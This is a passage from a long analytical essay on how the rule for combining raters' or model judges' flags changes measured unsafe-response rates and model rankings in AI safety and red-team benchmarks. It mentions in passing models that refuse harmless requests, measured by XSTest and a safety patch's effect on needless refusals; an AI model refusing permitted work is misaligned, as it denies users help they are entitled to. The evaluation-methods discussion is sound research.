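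Another reason for red teams to take a lone flag seriously is that attacks produce more unsafe responses. With the three raters in the previous section's example, a response with a lone flag has a 1.4% chance of being unsafe when 2% of all responses are unsafe. The chance rises to 26% when a third are unsafe, which is close to the success rate Anthropic's attackers reported. At 26%, the any-rater rule is much easier to justify by the cost formula.

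MLCommons makes the argument about misses explicitly, and for a benchmark with fixed prompts. When choosing how to combine the model judges for AILuminate, it prioritized repeatable results and a low rate of passing violations as safe. It reasoned that most of the models under test have had safety training, so unsafe responses are rare and the evaluator must catch them. MLCommons can also adjust each judge's threshold to trade missed violations for false alarms, or the reverse.

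Rarity alone is a poor reason for this choice, because it means more false alarms for each extra unsafe response caught, as the cost formula shows. MLCommons acknowledges that its evaluator has a high false-alarm rate and probably overcounts unsafe responses. The human labels behind the judges come from a simple majority of three, but the benchmark's final verdict favors false alarms over misses.

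### Does comparing models call for a majority?

A benchmark that ranks models needs to limit both kinds of error, because counting refusals as harmful answers makes careful models look worse than they are, and counting harmful answers as refusals makes careless models look better. This alone does not require a majority rule, since even a very strict evaluator could rank the models correctly if its errors affected every model equally.

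MLCommons relies partly on this idea. Most AILuminate grades depend on the ratio between a model's score and the score of a reference system, and the same evaluator judges both, so MLCommons expects much of the bias to cancel. Some of it will remain, because false alarms add to both scores and pull the ratio towards 1. Take an invented example in which the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 3% of safe responses:

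| | Truly unsafe | Evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Reference system | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Ratio | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Grade | Very Good | Good |

The model still scores better than the reference system, but it drops a grade. The top grade, "Excellent", depends on the score itself rather than on this comparison, and requires 0.1% or less. With this evaluator, even a model that never gave an unsafe response would score 3% and miss the grade.

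The case for a majority is stronger when a benchmark tests harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. XSTest, for example, contains harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. Suppose three raters judge whether a model complied, and one "complied" vote is enough to count the response as compliance. That vote produces a failure on a harmful prompt but a success on a harmless one, so a model with many borderline answers would look both more dangerous and more helpful than it would under a majority rule. A majority of an odd number of raters avoids this distortion because it treats both labels alike.

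The way a benchmark treats doubtful responses can lower its measured rate of unsafe responses, whereas a single-flag rule tends to raise it. SORRY-Bench counts a response as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, and counts everything else, including nonsense, as refusal. When Xie and colleagues encoded their requests in Morse code or simple ciphers, most models failed to understand them and produced gibberish, so their fulfilment rates fell. In the LaMDA test, by contrast, a "maybe" counted against the model.

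Researchers also often use a majority because they want stable reference labels. They use these labels to train and check model judges and to sort prompts, and a label that changes with the rater is less useful for all three. In their paper on the prompt bank, Young and Moody argue that a single judge's bias can be as large as the differences a study is trying to measure. With five usable votes, the majority is wrong only if at least three judges make the same mistake. Young and Moody chose judges from different developers to make this less likely, although the earlier evidence on correlated errors shows that this does not guarantee independent mistakes.

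Some direct evidence suggests that these labels are stable. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, enlarged the bank to 6,675 prompts, replaced the panel of judges, and found that the distinction between code and knowledge still held. This supports using a panel for a clear question about prompts, but it provides little evidence about harder questions, such as whether an answer with a disclaimer and half a recipe is unsafe. Agreement already varied with the material in the first bank, where kappa was 1.0 for one source whose prompts all asked for code and 0.775 for the source with the most borderline prompts.

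SORRY-Bench shows that reference labels can be usable without a vote. A handful of trained people, working from a narrow definition, produced single labels consistent enough to train a judge. When raters agree on nearly everything, a majority vote requires extra ratings and changes few labels. Voting is more useful when raters often disagree, as the evidence above indicates they do in many red teams.

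### Is refusal easier to agree on?

Raters may agree more easily on refusal than on harm. Anyone can recognise "I can't help with that", while judging whether a set of instructions is dangerous may take expertise. If so, raters could reach a clear majority on almost every response in a refusal benchmark, but not in a red-team evaluation.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, an October 2026 study of prompts that mix English with Chinese or Spanish, used the same two annotators to judge both refusal and safety. They agreed on whether the model had refused in 183 of 185 responses (kappa 0.946) and agreed about as well on whether the response was unsafe (kappa 0.963, as mentioned earlier), so refusal was no easier for them to judge than harm.

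Model judges did find refusal easier. In a pilot for the same study, two of them labelled 2,376 responses from a Gemini model:

| Outcome | First judge only | Second judge only | Share on which they disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25 or 24 | 24 or 25 | 2.1% | 0.955 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 266 | 11.4% | 0.471 |

The judges' disagreements about refusal were evenly balanced, so replacing one judge with the other would barely change the refusal rate, but their disagreements about harm nearly all went one way. Both judges flagged 147 responses, and the second flagged another 266 that the first had passed. The violation rate would therefore be 17.6% under the any-rater rule and 6.2% if both judges had to flag a response. The second judge seems to have had a lower threshold for what counts as useful harmful detail. A majority vote cannot settle such a difference between two judges,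 and a third judge would settle it according to its own threshold.

The difference was much smaller in the main study. The two judges' kappa on unsafe responses was about 0.88 for both main models under test, compared with about 0.95 on refusal. In the pilot, one of the models gave very few unsafe responses, which makes kappa unstable and may explain part of the change.

The annotators' final labels also make it possible to check the judges against people. Each cell shows how many of the 185 responses the judge labelled in the same way:

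| Outcome | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 182 | 183 |
| Unsafe | 178 | 177 |

When judging harm, the two judges raised six and seven false alarms, and each missed one unsafe response. This fits the idea that models recognise refusal more easily than harm, but the difference is only four to six responses per judge, and the confidence intervals for the kappas overlap.

Agreement between raters may depend more on how precisely the question is worded than on whether it concerns refusal or harm. In the 2026 study, "unsafe" meant that the response supplied practically useful content that advanced a specific harmful request. This is close to what SORRY-Bench calls fulfilment, and raters in both studies agreed with kappas above 0.9. The reviewers at Anthropic judged how successfully an attacker had made the assistant "say something bad", and their kappa was 0.55. The studies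 also used different raters and conversations, so the difference in agreement can't be attributed to wording alone.

Some of the agreement on refusal also comes from the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues built Do-Not-Answer from questions that a responsible model should never answer directly, partly because people and software can easily recognise when a model declines. When a question, such as how to scare someone, could be read as harmless, they added a risky context or dropped it. They acknowledged that this might bias the selection of questions.

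Even with such questions, for two of the six models, Wang and colleagues found 26 responses whose harmfulness did not match whether they appeared to refuse. Some declined or criticised the request and then gave detailed harmful strategies. Others followed the instruction but contained nothing harmful, such as an offer to help interpret blood test results. A benchmark that records only whether the model appeared to refuse would misjudge these responses, however many raters agreed on the label.

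Agreement can also depend on how the model under test behaves. In Meta's tests, annotators agreed less on batches of responses from models that often violated the guidelines, such as Vicuna, and more on batches from models that rarely did. Plain refusals are easy to label, so raters will tend to agree about a model that refuses nearly everything. The same raters may disagree much more about a model that often complies, which would make the choice between one flag and a majority matter more.

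## Is a lone flag an error or a harm the majority missed?

When two of three raters pass a response and the third flags it, the votes alone are not enough to tell whether the flag is a mistake. The third rater may have skimmed the response or misread the guidelines, in which case the majority rule removes an error. But if the response contains a coded insult that only the third rater recognised, the rule removes the panel's one informed judgement.

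*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) uses "label noise" for a label that doesn't match the rater's own judgement, for example because the rater was tired or the instructions were ambiguous. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes "human label variation" for disagreement that arises because people sincerely differ or several answers are plausible. Under the first definition, a sincere flag is never noise, even when every other rater disagrees. An evaluator who enforces a written policy needs a stricter test than sincerity, because a rater can sincerely object to a response that the policy allows.

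### Enforcing a policy or recording beliefs

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a policy, as in *SimpleSafetyTests*, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own beliefs. When raters apply a policy, a lone flag means that somebody misapplied it or that the policy is unclear, and the evaluator can often find out which by rereading the response alongside the policy. When raters report beliefs, a lone flag records one person's opinion, and there is no answer key to prove it wrong. Careless mistakes are harder to spot in this case because they look like unusual beliefs.

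Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Splits expected among three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 | 39% |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 41% |
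| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 9% |

The last column multiplies the average disagreement by 1.5, as in the earlier formula for three raters. Detailed guidelines would cut the gap between the any-rater and unanimity rates from about 40 points to 9. The short definition did not reduce disagreement, and the raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions. An evaluation that gives raters one line about harm therefore probably records their own beliefs, even if its designers think they are enforcing a policy.

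Agreement can be high even when some raters saw a harm. Raters who follow detailed guidelines will pass a post they personally find hateful if the guidelines allow it, so their votes don't record the objection. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide which belief the guidelines express, and that this can exclude minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the decision. The guidelines are at least written down, so outsiders can read and dispute them.

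*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, takes a much stronger position. It says that treating disagreement as technical noise is a fallacy, and that annotation should map the diversity of human experience instead of searching for one right answer. Whether that approach suits safety ratings depends on how much of the disagreement comes from sincere differences between raters.

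### Objections that follow a pattern

If lone flags were all random slips, they would not depend on who the rater was or what the response contained. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a May 2026 study, looks for such dependence in the smaller DICES dataset. The researchers listed the concepts present in each conversation, such as "asks for advice" for the user or "changes the subject" for the chatbot, and fitted a small set of rules to each rater's votes. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation that matches any one rule counts as unsafe. To check the method, they had a language model label data as if weapons were acceptable, and then as if drugs were, and the fitted rules correctly showed the difference.

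Comparing each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels revealed both mistakes and defensible objections. Some raters flagged a conversation whenever the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly say whether changing the subject was acceptable. These flags point to a gap in the policy that a majority vote would have hidden.

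The researchers also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. Most groups had distinctive rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The examples comparing groups are fairly mild. In one, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but raters with a high school education or less did not.

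This is some evidence for real minority views, but only at the level of groups, and each group's label is the majority vote of its members. A small group can also differ from everyone else by chance. If 45% of all raters would flag a response, there is a 31% chance that most of a random group of 25 would flag it. The method also cannot find groups that are more lenient than the majority, because its rules can only move a conversation's label toward unsafe. The paper acknowledges that it shows which raters disagree about what, but not why.

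As a remedy, the paper suggests adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group is enough to declare a response unsafe. One careless rater could not trigger such a rule alone, an advantage over the any-rater rule. The violation rate would still rise with the number of groups the evaluator chooses to recognise.

### When the crowd objects and the experts do not

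Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, found that ratings of AI-generated images differed by demographic group. They recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. About 32 people rated each image, which five experts trained in safety policy had already judged.

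The researchers divided agreement within each group by agreement between the group and outsiders, so a ratio of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference to agreement. The ratio was about 1.1 for Black raters and 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z, both statistically significant. Random mistakes would not make members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. But the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.05 for men, women and each age group as a whole, so most of the disagreement remains even among people who share a gender or an age group.

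A quarter of the images were rated safe by the expert majority but unsafe by the diverse raters, especially images with stereotypes. The experts often objected to violent images that the diverse raters accepted. In DICES, too, the experts were stricter than the crowd, so neither group is more cautious in general.

The figure of 25% depends heavily on which images the researchers chose. The images came from an open contest in which participants submitted pictures they considered unsafe, and the study gave priority to those on which the experts disagreed with each other or with the participant. Because the paper lists how many experts called each image unsafe, it is possible to recount the experts' votes under each rule:

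| Rule for the five experts | All 5,219 contest images | The study's 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Any-rater | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| Majority | 53.4% | 24.1% |
| Unanimity | 44.2% | 5.5% |

The choice of rule moves the rate by 22 points in the contest as a whole and by 58 points in the study's sample, so the experts' majority is a much less reliable reference in the sample. The wording of the questions also matters. The diverse raters scored how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it might be to others, and the study used the higher score. All groups gave higher average scores for harm to others.

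The experts split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on seven images, which the researchers counted as "unsafe". A strict majority rule would have counted them as safe. The choice affects less than 1% of the images and, if anything, slightly reduces the number that the experts appear to have missed.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

Professional training does not remove disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists scored every response on eight five-point scales without knowing which model wrote it. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores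 that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on ADHD.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response makes the limits of an AI clear. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, while another gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. If a score of 2 or lower counted as a flag, at least 92% of the responses would be declared unsafe under the any-rater rule and none under the unanimity rule.

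Interviews showed why. The strict psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion could not settle this, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. But a developer could settle this dispute with one sentence in the rubric, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that raters would mostly follow it. The rubric's author would then make the value judgement instead of the raters.

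The study's harm scores are harder to interpret. The paper describes all eight scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but later treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strict about disclaimers gave the highest average scores on both, 4.73 and 4.78, and so saw either the most harm or the least, depending on which way the scales run. The paper's argument that each psychiatrist applied a consistent outlook relies partly on which direction is correct.

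### The same words, different labels

One way to test for careless reading is to look at which words each rater noticed. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted words to justify their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the 950 posts on which raters split, about half of the HateXplain test set. On 405 of these posts (42.6%), every rater chose "hateful" or "offensive".

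Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. Careless raters could produce the same concentration, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and is easy to confuse with either. These 405 splits matter to a safety evaluator only if the two labels are treated differently. If both count as flags, the votes on these posts are unanimous, and the share of split posts falls from about half to under 30%.

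The highlighted words are better evidence. In 58.2% of cases where two raters labeled one of these posts differently, the words both highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted. Some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.586) as for pairs who chose the same one (0.568). Raters who disagreed had therefore mostly reacted to the same part of the post. This makes skimming an unlikely explanation for most of the splits, though in a short post with one slur even an inattentive rater will highlight the slur. The overlap doesn't rule out that some raters misunderstood the difference between the labels.

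Muhumuza and colleagues accept that they cannot answer the question with their data. In any two-to-one split, the dissenting rater may have misread the post, and three raters are too few to tell whether that happened. The dataset has no information about who the raters were, so nobody can check whether people with similar backgrounds applied the same threshold.

### Choosing the raters and reading their reasons

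Google's STAR method for red-team evaluations (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) is meant to handle both kinds of disagreement by choosing raters for their knowledge and asking them to explain their ratings. The researchers collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a model break one specified rule of a safety policy. They assigned attacks on a demographic group to raters from that group, conversations on medical topics to medical professionals, and those on public affairs to fact-checkers.

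Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their scores were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator with the same kind of background read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a score and reasons. The method keeps all the ratings. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments and gave their own reasoning instead of picking a side. They never see splits between "probably broken" and "probably not broken", because those scores are only one step apart, even though only the first is a flag.

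Some raters came from outside the targeted group, so the researchers could test whether matching makes a difference. Members of the group flagged 45% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. The paper's text says that outsiders flagged 30%, but its table says 39%. The table also lists the two rules separately:

| Rule | Outsiders | Members of the targeted group |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
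| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. The separate figures suggest that the overall gap is nearer 5 points than 15.

The written reasons show differences that don't appear in the rates. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something prejudiced and the model failed to contradict it. Each group flagged things the other passed, so using only raters matched to the targeted group loses some objections as well as gaining some. Other disagreements came from different readings of the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks the rule, or whether the attacker is to blame for tricking the model. A clearer policy could settle these cases without a vote.

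### Whom the any-rater rule protects

The any-rater rule can catch a real harm that the majority missed, but it also lets the strictest or least careful rater decide alone that a response is unsafe. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated raters who answered up to a quarter of items at random on average. If five raters each independently answered a quarter of items at random, each would wrongly flag 12.5% of the responses they consider safe. The any-rater rule would then label 49% of the responses that all five consider safe as unsafe, compared with 1.6% under the majority rule.

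The any-rater rule also gives no extra weight to the people a response affects. A flag from someone in the group that a joke insults counts as much as a flag from someone who dislikes jokes. If the affected group makes up 10% of the rater pool, 73% of random three-person panels include none of its members, and no choice of k can recover an objection that nobody on the panel could raise. Assigning raters from the group, as in STAR, addresses this.

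Minority raters are sometimes more lenient than others. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Suppose two Black raters see an ordinary greeting as harmless, but a third rater, who doesn't know the dialect, flags it. The any-rater rule would wrongly label the greeting unsafe, while a majority rule would correctly label it safe. If the panel had one Black rater and two outsiders who both flagged the greeting, only the unanimity rule would label it safe. No single number of required flags protects minority views in general, because minorities are not always stricter than everyone else.

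### Data that could tell the readings apart

Repeat ratings can show whether a rater stands by a flag. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 posts as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen posts that earlier raters disagreed about. People contradicted their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time, and two different people disagreed 31.7% of the time. If nobody really changed their mind in between, lasting differences between people explain only about a fifth of the disagreement (6.1 of the 31.7 points), since the other 25.6 points match how often people contradicted themselves.

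That is a reason not to treat every split as a clash of values, though the sample is small and a rater who wavers may be torn rather than careless. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that raters who disagree with one another hold different views if each is consistent over time, but that if they are inconsistent, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. When two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not match the measurements. The two also barely agreed with each other on the offensive posts (kappa of 0.26). Few projects collect such data. The team searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

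Repeat ratings also miss consistent misunderstandings. The DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake two weeks later, but a written reason would have exposed it. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of whether one sentence implies another, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the reasons for it. Much of the variation remained after annotators had rejected their own errors, with an average of 1.5 different labels for each of the 500 items. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a simpler kind of reason, where raters record which guideline they applied. A flag is a misapplication if the cited guideline plainly doesn't cover the response, but if no guideline seems to fit, the rater may have found a gap in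 the policy.

Raters need time to write reasons for their flags, and those reasons may be inaccurate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. A rater who flagged a response by accident may later invent a good argument for the flag.

Information about raters' backgrounds can help tell error from real disagreement when there are enough raters. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, and that raters either report their group's label or answer carelessly. In simulated data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the model recovered most of the minority's labels, while standard methods did worse as the groups disagreed more often. Its estimates of how careless each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true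 values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone. But the simulated raters fit the model's assumptions. Real members of a group also disagree sincerely with one another, and the model would count a sincere dissenter as careless.

To check a lone flag, an evaluator could show the response to ten more people with a similar background to the rater who objected. If seven or eight of them also flag it, the original panel probably missed something. If none do, the flag was more likely a mistake or a personal view. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that doing this with hateful content repeatedly exposes people to slurs and threats against their own community, and they call for voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support.

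## Can the rule change which model or safety fix looks better?

Developers often run safety evaluations to compare two models, or one model before and after a fix. Changing the rule can affect the comparison because it can shift the two violation rates by different amounts, moving one a lot and leaving the other unchanged.

### How two models can change places

Suppose three raters judge 100 responses from each of two models:

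| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with no flags | 94 | 76 |
| Responses with one flag | 0 | 20 |
| Responses with two flags | 0 | 3 |
| Responses with three flags | 6 | 1 |
| **Any-rater rate** | 6% | 24% |
| **Majority rate** | 6% | 4% |
| **Unanimity rate** | 6% | 1% |
| **Mean flag rate** | 6% | 9.7% |

Under the any-rater rule, B's unsafe rate is four times A's, but under the majority and unanimity rules, A's rate is higher. B is probably safer if the 20 responses that only one rater flagged were flagged by mistake, but A is safer if those responses are harmful and the other two raters missed it.

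A majority vote can even disagree with every individual rater about which model is safer. Each rater flags six of A's responses. If B's 29 flags are split as evenly as possible among the three raters, each flags nine or ten of B's responses. Each rater alone would then report that A is safer, but the majority vote favours B.

With 100 responses per model, B's two-point lead under the majority rule could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about three points. The same lead would be statistically significant with about 1,000 responses per model, if the percentages stayed the same. The 18-point gap under the any-rater rule is already more than three times its own standard error.

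The models' order stays the same under every rule if one model has fewer responses with at least one flag, fewer with at least two, and fewer with all three. A reader without those counts can use the share of responses on which the raters split. Changing k moves both models' rates in the same direction, and neither by more than its share of split responses, so a lead larger than both shares holds for any k. In the example, the raters split on 23% of B's responses, so a two-point lead might not hold.

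The order can also reverse when raters agree more about one model's responses than the other's. In the example, kappa is 1 for A's responses and 0.12 for B's. Reversals are the biggest concern when one model fails rarely but blatantly and the other often gives borderline answers. If flag probabilities follow beta distributions with the same correlation for both models, the model with the higher mean flag rate has the higher violation rate under every rule. With other distributions, the order can reverse even when raters split equally often on both models.

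### Rankings in published evaluations

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of general and Korea-specific risks for models that take images and text, uses the any-rater rule for its main results. Two model judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, assess each response, and it counts as unsafe if either judge flags it. The designers chose this rule because the judges overlook different things. For example, GPT-5 nano flagged a list of techniques for manipulating public opinion, which Qwen3-235B passed as educational. Qwen3-235B flagged a comment that belittled protesting delivery workers, which GPT-5 nano passed because it contained no instructions.

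The designers also scored the 12 models under four ways of combining the judges' verdicts. The violation rates changed, but the same models were the most and least vulnerable. On the part of the benchmark about Korean issues, rates under the any-rater rule range from 10.4% to 48.6%, and changing the rule is unlikely to close a gap that wide.

GPT-5 nano is both a judge and one of the 12 models under test. If it judged its own answers leniently, a unanimity rule would let it clear all of them, whereas under the any-rater rule the other judge could still declare them unsafe.

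*UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that both read and produce images, also found the same ranking whether the models were scored by each of three model judges, by the three combined, or by human annotators. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on the rule, because taking the majority verdict on each response can reverse the order of two models even when every judge ranks them the same way.

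Models in the middle of a ranking are easier to reorder. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 versions of its instructions that all defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but it was the highest of the six under every version. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% versus 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% versus 16.8%). Zhang varied the wording rather than a voting rule, but wording that makes the judge stricter works much like a lower k.

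### A safety patch under two rules

Han and Takahashi provide the most direct evidence that the rule can change how good a safety fix looks. They tested a patch, a small change to a model's weights meant to restore refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them. Three model judges classified each response as refusing or complying. They measured the gain from the patch as the fall in the violation rate, averaged over five safety benchmarks.

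Han and Takahashi scored the same votes under several rules. One of them counts a response as safe if a single judge says so, which makes it the unanimity rule for "unsafe":

| Model family | Fine-tuned models tested | Gain under majority | Gain under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8.5 points | 26.6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 3.5 points | 23.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
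| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

The unanimity rule makes the patch look far better on the two families of small models and slightly worse on the two larger ones. It also changes which family benefits more. Under the majority rule, the patch helps Qwen3.5-27B more than Qwen3-1.7B, but under the unanimity rule it helps Qwen3-1.7B about eleven times as much.

The majority rate is the unanimity rate plus the share of responses with exactly two flags. After the patch, the unanimity rate on the Llama-3.2-1B models fell by 26.6 points but the majority rate fell by only 8.5, so the share with exactly two flags must have risen by about 18 points. The simplest explanation is that, for many patched responses, one judge now labeled the response a refusal while the other two still labeled it compliance. On Qwen3.5-27B, the share with exactly two flags fell by 3.5 points.

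Whether the patch appears to increase or reduce needless refusals depends on the rule. On harmless prompts, the patched Llama-3.2-1B models refused 2.1 points more often than before under the majority rule, but 4.7 points less often when one judge's "accept" was enough to count a response as an answer.

The effects can be this large because the three judges rarely agreed. Across 275,966 responses from patched models on all 15 of the study's benchmarks, all three gave the same label only 22.4% of the time, compared with 25% for three fair coins. The largest and smallest judges agreed on 36.2% of responses. The agreement figures for the three pairs imply that about 6% of responses received three different answers. That is impossible with only two labels, so some votes were probably unusable, and the 18-point estimate above is approximate.

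Relying on one judge would not have avoided the problem. On the Qwen3-1.7B models, the Llama judge alone found a gain of 2.0 points, the Qwen judge a loss of 3.0 and the Gemma judge a loss of 22.0. (These figures leave out one of the four models.)

Han and Takahashi don't report the gain under the any-rater rule, but it can be estimated from the single-judge figures. The violation rates under the three rules add up to the sum of the judges' own flag rates, so the gains under the three rules must add up to the sum of the judges' separate gains. For Llama-3.1-8B, the separate gains were +0.3, −3.8 and +2.5 points, a total of −1.0. Subtracting the gains of 1.3 points under majority and 0.8 under unanimity leaves a loss of about 3 points, so the any-rater rule would probably make the patch look harmful. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same calculation gives a gain of about 5 points. Unusable votes could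 shift either estimate.

Han and Takahashi had no human labels to check against, so these results don't show which gain is correct. A fourth model judge agreed with the majority label on 79.2% of 240 HarmBench responses. They chose the majority rule partly because the unanimity rule inflated the gains on the small models, but on the larger models the majority rule gives the higher gain. They advise readers to treat the exact number of points as approximate.

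They also compared the patch with two rival methods on the Llama-3.2-1B models, using only the majority rule. The patch gained 8.5 points, and the rivals gained 5.8 and 5.9. Changing the rule moved the patch's figure by 18 points, much more than its lead of less than three, so the three methods could well rank differently under another rule.

### Why rates from different papers don't belong in one table

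The patch study applied every rule to the same responses and votes, but different papers rarely share either. *SimpleSafetyTests* reports a violation rate of 1% for GPT-4, as judged by a majority of three people. *KSAFE-MM* reports 14.5% for GPT-5 nano on Korean issues, counting a response as unsafe if either of two models objected. These rates don't show that GPT-5 nano is less safe than GPT-4, because the prompts, language, judges and rule all differ.

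Chouldechova and colleagues set out when a comparison of attack success rates is sound. They treat each published rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds under a certain definition of success. It must make sense to compare the two probabilities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise without making them comparable.

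A difference in rules can break either condition. If every response is truly safe or unsafe, two papers with different rules are measuring the same thing with different error rates, and a reader who knows each rule's sensitivity and specificity can correct for the difference. If "unsafe" means only that enough people object, the papers are measuring different things. One might measure the share of responses to which at least one person in three objects, and the other the share to which most people object. No correction can convert one share into the other.

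Knowing which rule each paper used often isn't enough to rank two models. Suppose one paper reports that 10% of its model's responses are unsafe under the any-rater rule, and another reports 6% for its model under the majority rule, both with three raters. Even if the papers used the same prompts and equally strict raters, the first model's majority rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so either model could have the lower majority rate. The ranking is certain only when the any-rater figure is the lower of the two. If the first paper had reported 4%, its model's majority rate would be at most 4% and the other model's any-rater rate at least 6%, so the first model would have the lower rate under both rules.

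Papers that use the same rule with different numbers of raters have a similar problem, because adding raters can raise an any-rater rate but never lower it. Rates may not be comparable even when the rule and panel size are the same. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions moved one model's rate by 24 points, although the benchmark, responses and judge stayed the same.

### More responses or more raters?

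An evaluator who wants a reliable comparison has to decide how to use a limited number of ratings. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research studied this decision with a simulation. They started from five sets of real human ratings: toxicity ratings of social media comments, DICES, offensiveness ratings from 21 countries (D3code), and answers to two questions about work-related tweets (Jobs).

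For each simulated item, the program draws the probability of each label from a distribution fitted to the real data. It then uses those probabilities to draw K human ratings and K model A outputs. Model B's probabilities contain random noise, so A matches the human ratings better by design. The researchers varied K from 1 to 500 and the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000, and checked when a significance test could detect that A was better.

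The answer depended on how they scored the models. "Accuracy" takes the most common human label and the model's most common label for each item and counts how often they match. "Total variation" compares the full shares of each label, so a 60–40 split differs from a 90–10 split. The table shows the smallest number of ratings that revealed the difference when noise made up 30% of Model B's probabilities, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that many ratings:

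| Data | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

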